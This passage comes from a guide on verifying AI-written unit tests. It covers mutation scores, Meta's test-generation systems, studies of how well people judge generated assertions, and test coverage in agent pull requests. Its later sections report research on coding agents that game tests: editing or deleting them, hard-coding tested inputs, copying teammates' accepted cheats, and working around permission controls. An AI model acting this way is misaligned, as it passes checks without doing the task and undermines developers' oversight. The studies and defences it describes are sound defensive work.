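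The correct test, which expects 90, can't raise the score because it fails on the existing code. For example, the procedure in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) required every generated test to pass twice on the unmodified program before it could count. The procedure labelled any test that failed there "wrong-oracle" and removed it. Without this rule, a test that fails on everything would appear to kill every mutant, but the rule also treats the existing code as correct.

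The mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, not whether their expected values are right. Hamidi and colleagues found that generated tests often combine a well-chosen input with a wrong expected value, so an agent told to raise the mutation score could write many such tests and report success.

The developer can avoid this mistake by checking each surviving mutant against the requirement. Here the two programs differ only for an order of exactly 100 dollars, which costs 100 dollars in one and 90 in the other. Someone who knows the shop's rule will see that the mutant is right and fix the code. Mutation testing then helps the developer find the fault, even though the score could not identify it.

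### Generating tests from mutants at Meta

A model can also use mutants to decide which tests to write. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that Meta ran on 10,795 classes of Android code in late 2024 to guard against privacy faults. It worked as follows:

1. A model received a class, its existing tests and an earlier privacy bug, and wrote a version of the class with a similar fault.
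2. The system kept the faulty version if it compiled and passed all the existing tests, which meant that the tests would have missed the fault.
3. A model judged whether the faulty version really behaved differently from the original.
4. A model wrote a test to fail on the faulty version and pass on the original. The system ran the test to confirm this and to check that it passed consistently.
5. An engineer reviewed the test, with the fault it caught as an example.

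The system produced 9,095 faulty versions that passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as different from the original and ended up with 571 new tests. Almost half of these tests (277) ran no new lines, so a filter based on line coverage would have discarded them.

Many of the mutants were equivalent. In some, the model had only added a comment about a bug, without changing the code. The model that judged equivalence identified 47% of the equivalent mutants on its own. The figure rose to 96% when the team first removed identical copies and stripped out added comments.

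Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%. The rate was just over half at WhatsApp and 90% at Messenger, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect the two teams' cultures. The engineers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, but they accepted many others that covered complicated code or awkward special cases. They tended to reject tests of one-line functions and tests written in an outdated style.

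Acceptance shows that an engineer found a test worth keeping, which is weaker evidence than checking its expected value. The prompt also described the original class as "correct". This is reasonable when the aim is to stop later changes from breaking code already in use, but a test could preserve a privacy fault already in the class. Meta's catching tests, covered in the next section, are meant to find faults in new changes instead.

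### Read the assertions against the requirement

After the automatic checks, a person has to compare each expected value with the requirement. A good way is to read the input, work out the answer from the rule, and only then look at the expected value in the test. A reader who sees that value first may accept it because it looks plausible. If time is short, tests with boundary inputs and tests added to kill surviving mutants are good places to start.

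Some assertions are true but check too little. Shi and colleagues found that the models generally wrote strong assertions, but weaker ones for exceptions and for results with several values. If the discount function returned a receipt with a total, a discount and a delivery date, a weak test might check only that a receipt exists. The reader should look for a check on each value the requirement specifies.

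It also helps to go through the requirement and find the test for each part. The two tests at the start of this section contain no mistakes, so someone who read only the tests would approve both. Checking them against the requirement's "100 dollars or more" would show that no test uses 100.

### Look for mocks and other faults of form

A mock can hide a mistake in how two parts of a program work together. Suppose the discount function fetched its rate from a pricing service, and the test replaced the service with a mock that returned 0.9. If the real service returned 90, meaning 90 percent, the test would pass while customers paid a hundred times too much. The test can also become outdated if the service changes and nobody updates the mock.

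Coding agents use mocks somewhat more than other developers. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. Much of this gap may come from the kinds of project that use agents. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical rates were 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. In projects with more agent activity, the rates were 36% and 28%, which they call a small effect.

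These counts don't show how many of the mocks were unnecessary. Mocking a payment service in a unit test is normal, but mocking a simple calculation is usually a mistake. Hora and Robbes quote the programmer Kent Beck complaining that a model had chosen a mock "even though the actual object is fine". They recommend putting rules about mocks in the configuration file the agent reads at the start of a session. A rule might allow mocks only for the network, the clock and payments.

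Three other problems are worth looking for:

- **Expected exceptions.** A test that expects an error from an ordinary order may be enforcing a fault, as in the SciPy example in the previous section. A test that accepts any kind of error is also suspect, because it would pass if the call itself contained a mistake.
- **Duplicates.** Tests with orders of 200, 300 and 400 dollars add little to one another. Two tests with the same name are worse, because in a Python file the second silently replaces the first. In Bekmyradov's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reused the names of human-written tests and replaced them with trivial ones, which helped to lower the suite's coverage. Comparing the number of tests before and after will reveal this.
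- **Tests that restate the code.** A test might calculate its expected value as `total * 0.9 if total > 100 else total`. This repeats the fault in the test, so the two will always agree. An expected value should be a plain number that a reader can check against the rule.

Test smells are patterns that make tests hard to read or change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a test with a smell may still be good at detecting faults. It also cites earlier research in which most smells were present from a test file's first commit and developers rarely removed them later. The first review is therefore a good time to deal with them.

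Ag

ents' tests don't seem to be much messier than human-written ones. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026) found roughly similar levels of test smells in pull requests with and without agents, though the results varied more with agents. Yoshimoto and colleagues found that the typical AI-written test was 12 lines long, compared with 11 for human-written tests, and had equally simple logic. They also saw a risk of "assertion roulette", where a test contains several assertions and a failure doesn't make clear what went wrong.

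### How generated tests compare with human ones

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* compared a model's tests with projects' own tests on real Python bugs. The model's tests, written with information about each bug, caught four times as many bugs, but coverage barely reflected the difference.

Across these bugs and 23 other tasks, the generated tests ran 88.5% of the lines and the human-written tests ran 84.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

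The generated tests were also about three times as long, at 31 lines on average. The paper advises against replacing human-written suites, because they record intended behaviour that a model cannot infer from the code alone.

Bekmyradov tested whether good results on public projects carry over to private code. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote tests for LevelDB, a small open-source database library, and for part of SAP HANA, a closed-source commercial database. On LevelDB, all four models' suites scored 100% in mutation testing, while the human-written tests scored 53%. On SAP HANA, the best suite written from the source code alone scored about 10%.

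Adding header files, which list the types and functions the code uses, raised the best score on SAP HANA to 25%, and to 27% when Bekmyradov repeated the experiment. When the models instead extended a reduced set of the existing tests, the score rose at best from 34% to 40%. SAP keeps the score of its full human-written suite confidential, but Bekmyradov reports that it was well above all of these.

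Bekmyradov suspects that the models had seen LevelDB's own tests during training. That would explain why header files helped on SAP HANA but made no consistent difference on LevelDB. But SAP HANA also has about 40 million lines of code to LevelDB's 21,000, so memorization may not explain the whole difference. The perfect mutation scores are also less impressive than they look. One LevelDB suite scored 100% while running only 63% of the lines, so none of the mutants counted in the score can have been in the other 37%.

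Newer models would probably do better on both systems, but their only information about a company's private code would still come from what the developer gives them. A team with such code should measure a few test suites generated for it before relying on results from public projects.

### What tools can check and what needs a person

Tools can check whether a test runs, whether its result is stable, whether it can fail, which lines it reaches and which changes to the code it detects. They can also count mocks and find duplicate names. A team can run all of these checks before anybody reads the suite, because none of them requires knowing what the code is supposed to do.

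Someone who knows the intended behaviour has to decide whether each expected value is right, whether each mock behaves like the real service and whether the suite misses an important case. That person also needs to see the failing tests. Bekmyradov discarded failing tests, and acknowledges that some may have detected real faults.

For the discount function, this could leave a reviewer only the surviving mutant with `>=` to read, and perhaps a failed test that expected 90. Judging either one means deciding whether an order of exactly 100 dollars gets the discount, which someone who knows the rule can do in a few seconds.

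## How well people judge generated tests

Most assertions are harder to check than one about the price of a 100-dollar order, and people seem to be worse at judging them than they believe. In one recent experiment, programmers accepted about half of the wrong assertions and felt as sure of those judgments as of their correct ones.

### Judging assertions about small functions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could judge generated assertions. Older OpenAI models wrote the assertions, one correct and one wrong for each of 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. In an online survey, each participant judged ten assertions, about half of them wrong. For each one, they saw the function, a description of what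 it should do, the assertion and usually a comment explaining the assertion. They had to assume that the function was correct.

These assertions were postconditions, which, unlike the assertions in an ordinary unit test, should hold for every result the function can return. "Nobody pays more than the order total" would be a postcondition for the discount function.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and was no higher when they judged correctly. Those who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

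Reading assertions with this level of accuracy is a weak filter. Suppose a model returns 100 assertions of this kind and 10 are wrong. A developer as accurate as the average participant would keep 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% to 7%, and the developer would have rejected 23 correct ones.

### A wrong assertion that looks right

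The gap was widest for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. This is the wrong assertion, with the variables renamed:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in list1
                         if x in list2 and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion builds a list and compares it with the function's result. It goes through `list1` and keeps each element that also appears in `list2` and occurs exactly once in the result. This sounds like the description, but it fails when `list1` is [1, 1, 2] and `list2` is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. Both 1s in `list1` meet the assertion's conditions, so it builds [1, 1] and rejects the correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

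Of the participants who saw the correct assertion for `common`, 92% accepted it. That assertion requires every returned element to appear in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates. It counts as correct under Kaufman and Murali's definition because it never rejects a correct result. But a function that always returned an empty list would also pass. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the assertion could detect.

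Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what a model writes, or that finding a mistake may be harder than confirming that there isn't one. Trust in the model can't explain everything, because the pattern was reversed for a function called `match_parens`, where 82% recognised the wrong assertion and only 18% the correct one.

### How people reached their answers

Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, including `common`. They used five methods, often several at once:

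- comparing each part of the assertion with the description or the code;
- tracing the assertion's logic from start to finish;
- working through an example that the assertion accepts;
- working through an example that the assertion wrongly rejects;
- relying on intuition.

Answers that involved intuition were wrong more often than the rest. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 answers, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

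People mostly looked for a wrongly rejected example after they suspected a mistake. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those it confirmed an earlier impression. This may explain the result for `common`. The wrong assertion mentions both lists, sorts the elements and checks that something occurs once, so each part of the description has a counterpart. A reader who compares the parts finds nothing missing and has no reason to try [1, 1, 2]. So it makes sense to try an awkward input, such as a list with duplicates, before accepting an assertion that looks right.

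The ten programmers answered 78% of the questions correctly. Based on the survey results for the same functions and the same mix of correct and wrong assertions, the expected score was about 56%. Reasoning aloud may have helped, but the two groups were different people, and the ten always had an accurate comment to read. Kaufman and Murali had also picked three of the functions because their results were extreme, and those results would probably have been less extreme in any second group.

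### Whether explanations or experience help

Participants in Kaufman and Murali's study were no more accurate with a comment than without one, though the researchers had expected comments to help. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly made no significant difference to accuracy, and people spent about 20 seconds longer on those assertions.

Some comments left out a condition. For example, one comment on the correct `common` assertion mentioned sorting and membership of both lists but not the removal of duplicates. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment. It was significantly lower than with exact comments, but not significantly lower than with no comment, so incomplete comments may not be worse than none. But they raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 without improving accuracy.

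All of these comments described the assertion. The experiment didn't test comments that quote the requirement instead.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. With 86 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result gives little reason to expect senior developers to judge tests more accurately than junior ones.

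The results may not apply directly to ordinary unit tests, which are usually simpler. Participants did better on assertions that checked an arithmetic equality, and `amount_due(100) == 90` is similar to those. Newer models might also make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to see. Participants could assume the code was correct, so the experiment didn't cover the case where a test and the code share a fault.

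### Judging ordinary tests of faulty code

An older study, *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017), had 54 graduate students each judge 15 generated tests against the documentation. The students could run and debug the code. The tests came from a conventional tool rather than a language model: Microsoft's IntelliTest, which runs the code and records whatever it returns as the expected result. The two C# libraries each contained three planted faults, so some of the tests were fault-enforcing, meaning they treated faulty behavior as correct.

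The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that enforced a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two students judged all 15 tests correctly.

| Experiment | What people judged | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman and Murali | Statements about every result | 74% | 49% |
| Honfi, Bitcoin library | Tests of particular inputs | 80% | 77% |
| Honfi, mathematics library | Tests of particular inputs | 77% | 60% |

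Particular inputs may be easier to judge, but the students had other advantages, such as being able to run the code. Their mistakes often involved behaviour that the documentation left implicit. One fault was in a check for impossible inputs, which students could infer only from the mathematical definition. In another case, most students rejected a correct test because it required the code to raise an error.

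A later paper, *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2019), added a second round of the experiment and reported a median error rate of 20% for 106 students. Judging a test took two minutes on average.

People overlooked wrong assertions even before language models wrote them. According to *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool* (2018), developers misjudged 9% to 32% of correct invariants and 26% to 59% of incorrect ones. Invariants are general statements about a program, similar to postconditions, that a tool infers from the program's runs.

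### Testing with and without a model

People who misjudge individual tests can still find more faults with a model's help. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) gave students an hour to find defects in a Java library of data structures. Their analysis compared 30 students who used a model, mostly ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, with 48 people who had tested the same library for an hour without a model in an experiment more than a decade earlier.

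| | With a model | Without a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tests per person | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Average defects found per person | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Distinct defects found by the whole group | 33 | 24 |
| Average wrong tests per person | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Wrong tests as a share of all tests | 8.6% | 10.0% |

A test counted as wrong if it failed on a version of the library without the planted defects and contradicted the documentation. Most of the wrong tests were probably false alarms, but some may have been fault-enforcing.

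The students with a model wrote more than twice as many tests, and about the same share were wrong, so they both found more defects and kept more wrong tests. A defect counts as found if a single test exposes it, however many other tests are wrong. Extra tests can therefore only increase the number of defects found, but they also bring extra mistakes. The average student with a model kept about 0.8 wrong tests for each defect found, compared with 0.7 in the earlier group.

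Wrong tests were a bigger problem among the most successful testers. The ten students who found the most defects with a model found 31 distinct defects between them and kept 78 wrong tests. The top ten in the earlier group found 24 and kept 23 wrong tests.

The students can't have checked every test very carefully. Participants in Honfi and Micskei's experiments took an average of two minutes per test. At that rate, checking 59 tests would take almost two hours, and the whole session lasted only one. Tests of familiar data structures are probably quicker to judge, but the students also had to request and run the tests in that hour.

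The comparison wasn't randomised, and the two groups may have differed in training as well as in tools. Students in the newer group could also withhold their results. Three of 34 did, and weaker students may have been more likely to. The newer group had the library's documentation and compiled code but not its source, so the models couldn't copy expected results from faulty lines.

### How students checked what the model wrote

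Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman (2026), in *How students use generative AI for software testing*, watched 12 students write tests for two short text-processing methods. The students could use ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 at the time, as much or as little as they liked. In 10 of the 24 sessions, the student relied mainly on the model for both the test ideas and the code, while in 7 the student mainly supplied both. In the other sessions, students mixed these approaches or divided the work with the model, with one proposing tests and the other writing them.

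Every student who requested a whole test suite at once had to correct it, mostly by changing expected results. For example, one method returned the first character after each colon. The generated test gave the first letter of each following word as the expected result, but a space followed each colon, so the method correctly returned spaces.

The two methods came from an established library, so changing the expected result to match the code was probably the right way to repair the test. If the code had been faulty, the same edit would have produced a test that required the faulty behavior.

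Students also said they felt less responsible for tests they hadn't written and were more inclined to accept them uncritically. Yet they commonly distrusted the model and complained about the quality of its tests, so doubting a model doesn't necessarily lead people to check its work.

The students' test suites killed 89% of mutants on average, compared with 79% for developers who had done the same tasks without AI in an earlier study. Students who relied heavily on the model did about as well as those who wrote their own tests, and weren't clearly faster per assertion. But the study was small, and mutation scores don't show how well the students judged the expected results.

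### Meta's catching tests

Meta has tried asking people a narrower question, using catching tests, which pass on the current code but fail on a proposed change. The failure shows that the change alters some behaviour.

Suppose the shop's function correctly uses `>=`, and a developer tidying it up types `>` by mistake. A test that expects an order of 100 dollars to cost 90 passes on the old version and fails on the new one. The test would also fail if the shop had deliberately changed its rule, so the failure alone doesn't prove the new version is wrong. Somebody has to say whether the change was intended.

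*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to generate catching tests. The simpler one, called "dodgy diff", treats the proposed change as a mutant of the existing code. A model then tries to write a test that passes on the existing code and fails on the changed code.

In the other workflow, a model uses the code and the title and summary of the change to infer what the developer was trying to do, then lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For each risk, the system makes a mutant of the existing code and generates a test that detects the mutant. It then runs these tests on the proposed change and keeps those that fail. In the shop example, the model might infer that the developer only wanted to tidy the function, and list a shifted boundary as a risk.

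In a ten-day comparison, the intent-based workflow produced a failing test for 7.9% of the changes it was applied to, and the dodgy diff workflow did so for 4.0%. Tests from Meta's mutation-guided generator, which were generated without information about the change, failed on 1.6%.

Most of these failures were false alarms, so Meta filtered them in two ways. One filter uses fixed rules to look for signs of a false alarm, such as a broken mock, a crashed test runner, or a test that requires the code to call a function an exact number of times. It also looks for signs of a real fault, such as a true-or-false result that flips when nobody has edited the expression behind it, or any change in behaviour when the developer meant only to reorganise the code.

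The other filter is a group of language models, including Llama 3.3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They read the test, its failure, the change and the inferred intention, then rate how likely the failure is to reveal a bug. In a trial on 600 failures, discarding the lowest-scoring ones reduced the number people had to review by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded failures were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues note that this isn't impressive because nearly all the failures were false alarms. They believe the filter missed no real bugs, but they report no count to confirm it.

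A member of the team then decided which of the remaining failures to raise with an engineer. The engineer received a message describing the change in behaviour and asking whether it was expected. For the shop, it might read, "An order of exactly 100 dollars used to cost 90 and now costs 100. Is that expected?" The engineer needed to look at the test only if the answer was no.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team sent 41 such messages. Eight revealed real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. Of the other four, two led engineers to add protective code, and in two the author abandoned the change.

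Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. If each of the other 33 messages took five minutes, engineers spent about 20 minutes on false alarms for every real fault. That seems worthwhile, although the estimate leaves out computing and the time the team spent choosing which failures to raise. Becker and colleagues found that a value changing from true to false is easy to judge, but a change in the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer.

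Meta (2026) presents catching tests as a way to avoid reviewing test code altogether. Its claim that they need human review only when they catch a bug is too strong, since 33 of the 41 messages were false alarms. Skipping review of the test code is reasonable for a test that Meta discards after one use. But the same workflows also produced nearly 8,000 passing tests in a month, which Becker and colleagues suggest keeping for the long term, and somebody would still have to check that their expected results are right.

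### Whether Meta's question is easier to answer correctly

An engineer answering Meta's question has three advantages over a participant in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The question is about one specific behaviour, so the engineer doesn't have to think through every possible result. The engineer also made the change recently and knows what it was for. Finally, the message shows the old behaviour beside the new one, whereas the participants had to work out for themselves which inputs to consider.

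But the author of a change may have the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake. If a developer misreads the discount rule as "more than 100 dollars" and rewrites the function to match, a price that rises from 90 to 100 will look intended to them. A colleague who knows the rule would be a better judge. Meta's question also can't reveal a fault that was already in the code, such as a function that used `>` from the start, because the old and new versions behave the same way.

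It isn't yet clear that people answer Meta's question more reliably. Kaufman and Murali knew which assertions were wrong, so they could count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. At Meta, the engineers' answers were the main evidence of whether a change was faulty. The 8 out of 41 figure measures how often a message pointed to a real fault, but not how often an engineer dismissed a real fault.

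To find out, someone would have to track the 33 dismissed changes and see whether any later caused a failure. Even if none did, the sample is so small that the true rate of wrong dismissals could still be as high as about 9%. Someone would also have to do a similar check on at least a sample of the failures that the filters discarded.

A fair comparison would use the same changes for both tasks, some with known faults and some with effects confirmed as intended. Researchers could randomly show each engineer either a generated assertion or a question about the behaviour, and record missed faults, false alarms and the time taken. Most of the changes should be harmless, as they are in practice, because people who keep answering "yes, that's expected" may stop thinking about the question. Some of the faults should come from real misunderstandings of a requirement, since an author would easily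 spot a planted typing error. Some engineers should judge their own changes and others a colleague's, to separate the effect of the question from the effect of knowing the code.

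## When one agent writes both the code and its tests

A developer who misreads a requirement will have trouble noticing that the finished code breaks it, and a coding agent that writes a feature and its tests in one session has the same problem. The agent can also change a failing test instead of fixing the code, which a separate tester would not allow.

### One misreading in two files

Suppose the discount function doesn't exist yet. A developer asks an agent for "10% off from 100 dollars, with tests", and the agent takes this to mean more than 100 dollars. It writes the condition `order_total > 100` and these tests:

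```python
def test_no_discount_at_100():
    assert amount_due(100) == 100

def test_discount_above_100():
    assert amount_due(110) == 99
```

Both tests pass, although one of them expects the wrong value. This suite would still score higher on automatic checks than the earlier one with orders of 50 and 200 dollars, because it tests the boundary. The developer learns that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the request, but not whether that interpretation is right.

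Some arithmetic shows how much an independent tester could add. Let *p* be the share of tasks in which the code follows a misread requirement. Let *r* be the chance that the tests then contain the same misreading, and assume that they catch it otherwise. The share of tasks with misread code and passing tests is

*p* × *r*.

When one agent writes both the code and its tests from one reading of the task, the tests almost always repeat any misreading in the code. If the agent misreads 5% of its tasks, about 5 in 100 end with wrong code and passing tests. If a separate tester made the same mistake equally often but for unrelated reasons, the figure would fall to 1 in 400. The real figure with a separate tester is probably somewhere between the two, because a vague phrase like "from 100 dollars" can mislead several readers in the same way. Asking the first agent for twenty more tests wouldn't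 help, since they would all follow the same reading.

An agent's own tests catch slips, where the code does something the agent didn't intend, such as multiplying by 0.09. But an agent that runs its tests usually fixes slips before anyone sees them, so the errors that remain are mostly misreadings of the task. That may be why agents' own tests helped so little in Cuadron and Gupta's study.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

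Many changes by agents come with no tests. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed code outside the test files, 50.4% changed no tests. In Python, about seven in ten of the pull requests that changed no tests added a feature or fixed a bug, so they were not all trivial edits.

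Based on the study's counts, projects merged 77% of the pull requests without test changes and 62% of those with them. The size of the pull requests may explain some of the difference. Haque and colleagues found that the typical pull request with tests changed three to ten times as many lines as one without, depending on the agent.

A project's existing tests only partly make up for missing ones. They ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In about two thirds of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

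Where agents did change tests, average coverage of the changed lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 36% of these Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones. Most of the Python pull requests without a gain did contain new tests, but those tests ran code other than the changed lines. In the Java ones, existing tests often covered every changed line already. In the few remaining Java cases, the agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Deleting a test is right when the feature it tests has been removed, so these counts don't establish that the agents deleted tests because they failed.

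How often an agent includes tests varies a good deal. The table shows Haque and colleagues' figures for July 2025, the last month in their data, except in the final column, which gives the median for pull requests with tests across all months.

| Agent | Pull requests in July | Share that added or modified a test file | Test lines changed per 100 other lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 9,089 | 58% | 61 |
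| Claude Code | 244 | 55% | 42 |
| Copilot | 2,098 | 44% | 87 |
| Devin | 679 | 34% | 56 |
| Cursor | 1,029 | 23% | 42 |

The agents did different kinds of work, which explains part of the spread. But even among pull requests that added a feature, the share with tests ranged from 30% for Cursor to 58% for Claude Code.

Half of Codex's pull requests with tests closed within a minute of opening, and 85% were merged. A minute is too short to read much code, though some developers may have read the work before the pull request was opened.

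### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent often works until the tests pass, but it can make them pass without doing what the developer asked. Suppose the shop introduces a second rule, 20% off orders of 500 dollars or more, and a developer writes a test that checks that an order of 500 dollars costs 400. The existing function charges 450. Instead of adding the new rule, an agent could make the function return 400 only for an order of exactly 500, change the test to accept any price below 500, or delete the test. In each case, the tests would pass, but an order of 600 dollars would still cost 540 instead of 480.

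Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. It is hard to measure in ordinary projects because the test report looks the same whether or not the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using tests that no agent could pass honestly. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, either by changing one expected value or by adding an assertion that conflicted with another. Agents were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions.

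The team built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench, which collects real issues from open-source projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short puzzles. When the team changed one expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the project tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. When they added conflicting assertions, it passed 54% of the project tasks. Agents cheated more on project tasks that were easy in their original form, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

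The models also used different methods. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, also wrote special cases for the tested inputs or changed how the program compared values.

These rates would be much too high as estimates for everyday work, where an agent can pass most tests honestly. They matter when a test is wrong or out of date, because an agent may then change correct code to pass it.

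Newer models seem to cheat less. *Reward Hacking* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which contains Anthropic's published evaluations of that model. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% and 37.5% of cases, respectively. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

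Part of the improvement may depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported quick, tentative results from tasks that contained a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, adding a sentence that said it was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in a separate task that was not designed as a trap. A low rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a company's own code.

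### Cheating spreads between agents

Teams now run several agents on one codebase, and each can see what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test the effects of this visibility. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. The rules forbade cheating to pass that test, so an honest agent had to either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

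When working alone, 7% of agents using one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models cheated. In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible.

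In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was left out. A developer who writes "you're done when the tests pass" may be giving an agent much the same message.

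Some agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after two warnings. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

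Cheating could carry over to later work. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no code was labeled as accepted, cheating spread widely on the first problem but disappeared on the second.

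Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in a real project. They do suggest that a reviewer who rejects a pull request that introduced a special case should also remove the special case from the code and from any notes that later agents will read.

### Instructions and a way to stop

The easiest defence is to tell the agent what to do when a test looks wrong. Zhong and colleagues compared a loose instruction, which told the agent to implement the description, with a strict one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. In a separate comparison, they let the agent end the task by asking for human help. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with conflicting assertions.

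| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | Another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict instructions | Puzzles | 92% to 1% | o3: over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions | Projects | 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| Option to ask for help | Projects | 54% to 9% | o3: 49% to 12% |

Strict wording made a large difference on puzzles but a small one in projects, where the option to stop had a much larger effect. That option was less effective for Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks. Someone also has to answer when an agent stops. For the shop, the answer might be a single sentence about which orders get 20% off.

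### Protecting the tests

Making test files read-only prevents an agent from weakening or deleting them. In ImpossibleBench, this worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, and it preserved performance on the original tasks. The agent can still add special cases to the code to pass the tests. Another drawback is that when the requirement changes, somebody else must update the tests before the agent can finish.

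The restriction on the agent's access to the tests should not depend on its cooperation. Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission controls during internal use. Zhong and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring, and a team can do the same before the test run that decides whether to merge.

An agent that never sees the tests has no expected values to copy into special cases. Hiding the tests brought cheating in ImpossibleBench close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less information. The shop could compromise by showing the agent the tests for 99 and 200 dollars and hiding the one for exactly 100 until the end. The developer would then have to withhold feedback such as the error message "expected 90, got 100", which reveals the hidden test.

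Finalizing the tests before the agent writes any code keeps the expected results independent of the code, but someone still has to check those results against the requirement. Neither ImpossibleBench nor Vaid's experiments compared test-first work with the usual order, so neither measured its benefit. They do show the risk of locking in a wrong test, which led agents to cheat.

### Giving the tests to another model

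A separate session or a different model can write the tests from the original requirement. It should not receive the first agent's summary, because a summary reading "discount above 100 dollars" would pass the misreading on. Konstantinou and colleagues got better results from a fresh conversation, which supports this, but the gain came from hiding the faulty code. They didn't measure how often two sessions misread a request in the same way, or whether another company's model would do better than a second session with the same model.

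Apart from the extra computing, the main drawback of using separate agents is that someone has to settle their disagreements. As an invented example, suppose the coder and the tester each misread 5% of tasks, and that when the coder misreads one, the tester makes the same mistake 40% of the time. The formula from the start of the section then gives 2 tasks in 100 where wrong code passes its tests, down from 5. In another 3, the tests expose a misreading in the code, and in 3 more, wrong tests reject correct code. Someone who knows the rule has to settle all six disputes. If the agents settled them instead, one could persuade the other to adopt its misreading, and wrong code would again pass its tests.

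### Reading every change to an existing test

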